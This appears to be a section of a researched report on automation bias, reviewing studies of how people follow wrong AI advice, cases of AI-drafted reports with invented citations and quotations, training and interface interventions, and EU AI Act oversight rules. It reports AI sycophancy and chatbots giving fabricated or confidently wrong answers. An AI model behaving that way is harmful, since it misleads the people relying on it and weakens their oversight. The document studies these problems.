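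*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent prose of language models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

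Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with errors for three of the six patients scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three patients for whom both groups were offered correct advice, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only physicians who consulted it, and only their scores for the other three patients, reading bad advice lowered the score for that patient by about 14/(0.5 × 0.7), or 40 points.

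These physicians still showed automation bias after the course, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that level. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, according to the review, but this must refer to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

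Less experienced people may benefit most from good AI advice and also be most easily misled by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of that gain. The review of medical education reports that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Both findings apply to the manager when she reads a score for a project she doesn't run, because she isn't a specialist in it and can't easily check the score.

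### Cognitive surrender among lay users

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people with no special training seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

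Participants with AI access could consult a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious but wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the correct one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

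Shaw and Nave call the first outcome cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer without critical evaluation. The 73.2% overstates how often the AI caused the error, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with AI access got 31.5% right when it was wrong, a loss of 14.3 points, although they had consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the AI made no difference when nobody consulted it, the loss on the puzzles where they did was

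$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

In that experiment, people followed the AI's wrong answer about 80% of the time. They would therefore have avoided roughly a third of those errors on their own. In the rest, the AI confirmed a mistake they were likely to make. A flattering chatbot also does harm this way, but here nobody had told the AI what they thought.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some of its participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the AI after consulting it. d′ (discernment) and c (skepticism) are calculated from those rates.

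| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

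Payment with feedback mainly improved discernment. People followed more of the AI's right answers and far fewer of its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose by about 19 points, to 37.1%, though they still adopted well over half. Because the AI erred at random, people could learn from the feedback that it was unreliable but not which answer would be wrong next, so they must have been solving more of the puzzles themselves. They also did better on a puzzle without AI, with 64.2% correct compared with 42.4%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

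The 30-second limit cut corrections by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. People under time pressure also followed fewer right answers, possibly because some ran out of time. The change in discernment was not statistically reliable.

Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0% in the first experiment, although half of what it told them was wrong. They had little reason to feel less confident, because nobody in that experiment learned the correct answers, and managers seldom find out quickly whether they were right either.

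### Whether distrust of AI helped

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI least made the fewest of these errors, as we would expect if general distrust protects people. Across the three experiments, the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it were 4.36 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 6.46).

This is the best evidence that general skepticism toward AI is useful, but it has limits. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have influenced their ratings. In the second experiment, people with more trust were more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. This shows that they were less skeptical, but doesn't clearly show that they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Scores on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar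 problems) and a liking for effortful thought also predicted who would correct the AI.

Distrust also protected people partly by keeping them away from the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or not at all. They trusted AI less than the others did, with an average score of 3.45 compared with 4.44, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether the AI would have been right. The manager can also avoid a chatbot, but her dashboard shows her the 87 before she has formed her own view.

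Skitka's evidence is harder to interpret because her table and text disagree. Her table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions), yet she writes that those who rated the aid most reliable made the fewest. The table seems more likely to be right, since students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors. But vigilance could explain both the low opinion of the aid and the low error rate, because a student who watched the gauges would catch the aid's mistakes and know how common they were.

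The medical trials varied the advice, not the doctors' attitudes, so they can't settle whether skepticism toward chatbots carries over to other tools. None of the studies measured distrust caused by a chatbot's flattery. Shaw and Nave's participants rated AI as a whole, and someone who finds a chatbot insincere may still rate AI highly because it is good at puzzles.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust automation too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies on how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people used details from business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw a statistical model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the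 next ten predictions would depend on their own answers or the model's.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. But people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had just seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

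The harm from rejecting an algorithm is easy to overlook because nobody sees the errors it would have prevented. Suppose the dashboard is right about 90% of projects and the manager, on her own, is right about 75%. If one embarrassing score makes her ignore the dashboard for the next 100 projects, she will make about 15 more mistakes than if she had always followed it.

Shaw and Nave's participants did not react this way. Those who received feedback saw the AI fail repeatedly, yet they followed its right answers slightly more often than those who received none. This may be because they could judge each answer separately and check it with a little arithmetic. The forecasters had to accept or reject the model for all ten predictions, without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. A health score shown without its records is more like the forecasts than the puzzles, so a manager who catches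 one bad score could go from accepting nearly every score to ignoring the column.

Whether people favor AI or avoid it also depends on the task. A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, described by MIT Sloan (2025), found that people prefer AI to humans only when they consider it more capable and see no need for a personal touch. A column of project scores seems to meet both conditions better than a medical diagnosis does, so people are probably more likely to rely on the scores too much than too little, at least until the first visible failure.

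### AI-drafted reports that passed review

Outside the laboratory, errors are discovered only when someone happens to find them. In 2025, the Australian government published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of a computer system that penalizes jobseekers. The review cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department, which had paid about A$440,000 for the review, caught these errors before publication. They were found by Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law. One of the invented works was a book credited to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations still stood.

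In the same year, West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety panel a report on the risks of admitting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match in Birmingham. The panel backed a ban. The report described an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. When members of Parliament questioned the chief constable, he at first denied that the force had used AI, then wrote to them in January 2026 that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The panel members could not have applied any doubts about chatbots to the report, because no one had told them that a chatbot had contributed to it.

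Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew or replaced rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including false quotations. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Because the drafts weren't reviewed at all, these rulings are weaker evidence of automation bias than the other two examples.

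The few cases that reach the newspapers can't give an error rate, because they don't show whether organizations issued a few hundred AI-drafted documents that year or a few million. They also overrepresent errors that outsiders can check. Rudge could search for a book and opposing lawyers could read the judgments, but hardly anyone outside the manager's company could discover that a project scored at 87 deserved a 61.

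## Trials of warnings, training and redesign, and oversight by non-experts

An organization that wants its staff to catch errors in AI output can warn them, train them or change the software they use. Warnings have achieved little so far. Labels warning of sycophancy slightly lowered trust in a chatbot but did not measurably reduce its influence. Results for training and redesign are more mixed. Whatever the organization chooses also needs to work when staff move from a chatbot to a dashboard.

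### Short lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave randomly chosen high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. These students and a control group then solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations. Like reader B in the earlier example, they became more skeptical but not clearly better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Students who can't solve a puzzle still don't know which answers to reject, even after reading that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

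Other training has gone better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Regulating use involves more than rejecting the model's wrong answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Training can also improve the advice itself. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who worked through a problem with an AI over several turns. Users' mistakes spread into the AI's responses, worsening its feedback and their final performance. After training in prompting and AI literacy, people got better advice because the AI copied their incorrect rankings less often. Their errors still spread through the conversation, however. The manager could use this skill in a chat but not on a dashboard, where someone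 else wrote the request that produces the score.

Training that only adds doubt may harm people who already reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports a field study of students who used ChatGPT for quiz problems. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 attempts (14.6%), and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13 (4.1%). The paper concludes that these students did not rely on AI too much, but if ChatGPT was seldom wrong, they could have followed nearly all of its errors and the second count would still be low.

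Practice with a helpful AI doesn't necessarily teach people to manage without it. In the study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged information much more accurately while an AI was helping them. When they judged further items alone afterward, their accuracy declined steadily over the four weeks, perhaps because they had come to depend on the AI or were tired. A manager whose dashboard flags doubtful figures might likewise get no better at finding them in a report without flags.

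These studies used conversations with AI, so they can't show whether a trained person would check a dashboard. To find out, researchers could teach one group to check a chatbot's answers, leave another group untrained, and then give both a dashboard with some wrong figures.

### People who always check and people who never do

Some people may check AI output out of habit, whatever tool they are using. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were right. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

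Of the 199 people, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. If everyone had the same 55% chance of doing so for each question, only five or six people would have checked all six and about two would have checked none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. People were not detectably more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones.

The table shows what predicted whether people chose the chatbot's answer. A value of 0.7 means the odds of choosing it roughly doubled, and −0.7 means they roughly halved. Each value is for an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor, except in the row on tone, which compares two groups. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

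| Predictor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | +0.54* | +0.71* |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55* | −1.87* |
| Warm tone instead of neutral | +0.66 | +0.72* |
| Knowledge of chatbots | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Ordinary web pages visited | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Other AI sources visited | +0.53* | −0.16 |

Trust, perceived difficulty and tone each shifted agreement with the chatbot in the same direction whether it was right or wrong. They changed how skeptical people were, but there was little sign that they changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that a warm tone increased agreement with wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers is nearly as large and only just misses statistical significance. Knowledge of chatbots did not make people reject more wrong answers, but it did make them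 more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because those who rejected its answer chose better among the three remaining options.

Only visits to other AI sources pointed toward better discernment, and the estimate for wrong answers could still be due to chance. Ordinary web pages may have helped so little because Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could easily confirm a mistake. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. The manager would check against her company's own task list and accounts, which are less likely to repeat the model's error.

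The split between people who always checked and people who never did may not reflect a stable habit, because the experiment took only about 20 minutes and all six questions were of the same kind. Someone who opened a search tab for the first question may have kept using it. Participants also knew that the extension was recording their visits, and every question came with a search button, which few dashboards have. Users of Claude Code rejected its plans far more often than its requests to run a command, so scrutiny can vary widely even within one product. Giving the 82 people who always checked a second task on a dashboard would show whether they also check there.

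The checkers rarely used the sources the chatbot supplied. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited came from its links, so a company that counts clicks on those links would miss most of the checking.

### Showing the evidence for each claim

Designers can also try to make checking easier. The interface tested in *PaperTrail* splits both a model's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Each researcher in the study edited text written by a language model once with this interface and once with ordinary source citations. The new interface lowered trust but did not significantly change reliance or the researchers' confidence in the finished text.

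*PaperTrail* measures reliance by Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, adjusted for the length of the text. This measures how much people changed, not whether they corrected the mistakes. If the manager inserts "not" into a 1,000-character report that says "the project is on track", she reverses its conclusion by adding four characters, including a space, for a distance of about 0.004. Someone who rewrites half of the report for style but leaves the false conclusion in place scores far higher.

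The experiment could also have missed a moderate change. With 26 people who each used both interfaces, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.55$$

standard deviations. The result is therefore good evidence that lower trust doesn't automatically produce much more editing, but weak evidence that the interface had no effect on the quality of the edits.

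Written work is harder to score than a quiz. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions, and explores measures of how closely people's writing resembles the AI's. These measures would have the same weakness as edit distance, since a text can closely resemble the AI's because the AI was right. Researchers could instead plant errors in a draft and count how many remain after editing.

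Participants in *PaperTrail* liked the detailed breakdown but found that it cluttered the screen. A dashboard with 40 projects has even less room for a list of claims and evidence under each score.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, in an experiment with 199 people. One asked people to decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise their decision. Another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made people wait for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

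Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice doesn't eliminate overreliance. Participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues decided first, yet most of them abandoned correct judgments when the AI disagreed and offered an explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also had people answer alone before they saw a language model's advice, then varied how the advice was presented. Some people saw the model's low-confidence words highlighted, and others got help without a direct answer. Such measures can reduce overreliance, but according to *PaperTrail* they often take more time and don't reliably help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

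The manager could use this method by writing down her own score for each project before she opens the dashboard. At two minutes per project, all 40 projects would take 80 minutes a week, and ten picked at random would take 20. If she wrote 60 for the office move and then saw 87, she would know which records to look up. This works only if she has information of her own, such as from a conversation with the movers. If she is guessing, her score will often differ from the dashboard's for no useful reason.

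### What Article 14 requires

Some employers will soon have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in critical areas of hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Software that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, but a health score for an office move normally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify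 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Skitka tested pairs who worked together rather than separately, and they made about as many errors as people working alone.

The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, which isn't enough to ensure that people catch errors. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid could be wrong but still missed many of the events it failed to announce.

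Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table lists the dates that now matter for oversight.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support AI literacy among staff (stricter until the 2026 amendment) |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the literacy duty |
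| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Most other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. An old system could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 14.

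The literacy duty applies more widely and is already in force, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Organizations formerly had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the 2026 amendment, they must only "take measures to support" its development and need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. An employer could perhaps comply by handing out a short text like the one Puppart and Aru tested, which made students reject more good advice without significantly reducing their errors.

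Companies also lack detailed instructions for complying with Article 14. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules, but the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

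### Can overseers do what the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks this does more harm than leaving a safeguard unused, because the presence of a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it.

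The experiments on automation bias support the first part of his argument, especially for non-experts. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers judged tutoring with the help of an AI. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so experience may have helped the tutors resist the AI, though they still got most of these questions wrong.

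More accurate AI can also make oversight harder. If one figure in 20 is wrong, the manager will find errors regularly and learn what they look like. If one in 2,000 is wrong, she may check for months without finding any and then stop looking. Total harm could still fall because there are fewer errors to miss, but her oversight would add little protection.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, treat the problem as one of design and testing. Employers can select and train overseers, limit the length of their shifts, and adjust the software they use. An auditor could then go through a checklist, which might include whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but a company could pass while its overseers miss most errors. The auditor could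 instead run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and count the faulty outputs they catch. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

Experiments of this kind need many errors to estimate precisely what share an overseer catches. If an auditor plants 20 errors and an overseer catches 16, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 200 planted errors and 160 caught, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. At a natural error rate of 5%, the auditor would have to show the overseer 4,000 outputs to include 200 errors. Planting errors more densely would shorten the test but might make the overseer unusually alert. Langer and colleagues add that the result may not apply to another workplace, and that it is unclear whether the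 company should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

For some faults, there is also no agreed correct judgment. An auditor can plant a wrong date to test whether an overseer catches it, but people define fairness in ways that can't all be satisfied at once, so it is harder to say whether an overseer should have rejected a decision as unfair. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact.

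Green's position is closer to theirs than it first appears, since both require evidence that a particular form of oversight works. The research so far supports Green's demand that this evidence come before the system is in use. Wrong AI advice has misled pilots, doctors and students, so an employer has little reason to assume that its own staff will do better until it has tested them.

### A check that needs no expertise

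Non-experts can still do some checks reliably, because not every check calls for judgment about the subject. Suppose the dashboard shows 200 figures, such as the number of overdue tasks or the amount spent on each project, and 10 of them are wrong. The manager picks 20 at random and compares each one with the task list or the accounts. Her chance of finding at least one error is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{190}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 0.66$$

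where the fraction is the share of all possible samples of 20 that contain only correct figures. She needs no opinion about language models to do this, and she can treat a chatbot's summary or a written report in the same way.

One sample is a weak test. Even if all 20 figures are correct, as many as 26 of the 200 could be wrong, using the usual 5% threshold. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 errors, she would have to trace 51 figures. If she instead drew a new sample of 20 each week, and 10 figures were wrong every week, she would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error within four weeks. These calculations assume that she recognizes every wrong figure she traces. If she overlooks three in ten, her chance of finding an error in a single sample falls from 66% to 52%.

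The sample has to be random. If she checks only the figures that look odd, she will miss errors that look normal, and if she follows only the links the software provides, its maker has partly chosen her sample. She also has to decide in advance what to do if she finds an error. One wrong figure in 20 suggests that about 10 of the 200 are wrong, but the true number could be much higher or lower, so she should trace more figures before deciding whether to correct the one number or abandon the dashboard.

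She can't learn from tracing whether the dashboard includes everything it should. In the earlier example, the coding agent's list of overdue tasks left out every task without a due date, though each task it did include was correct. To find such gaps, she would have to pick tasks at random from the company's records and look for them on the dashboard. Neither method will reveal errors in the records themselves.

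The 87 is harder to check than the figures around it. If a fixed formula produced it, she can trace the inputs and redo the arithmetic. If a language model chose it, no record contains the correct value, and she can check only the facts cited to support it. Those facts could all be true and still mislead, for example if the model picked three pieces of good news about a project in trouble.

Tracing also won't reveal a misleading choice of what to measure. The dashboard could correctly report that the office move is within budget and has no overdue tasks, but not track whether the new building will have working internet on the first day. Someone who has organized a move would probably notice the omission. A manager who hasn't would need to ask such a person what could make the project fail, then check whether the dashboard would show it.
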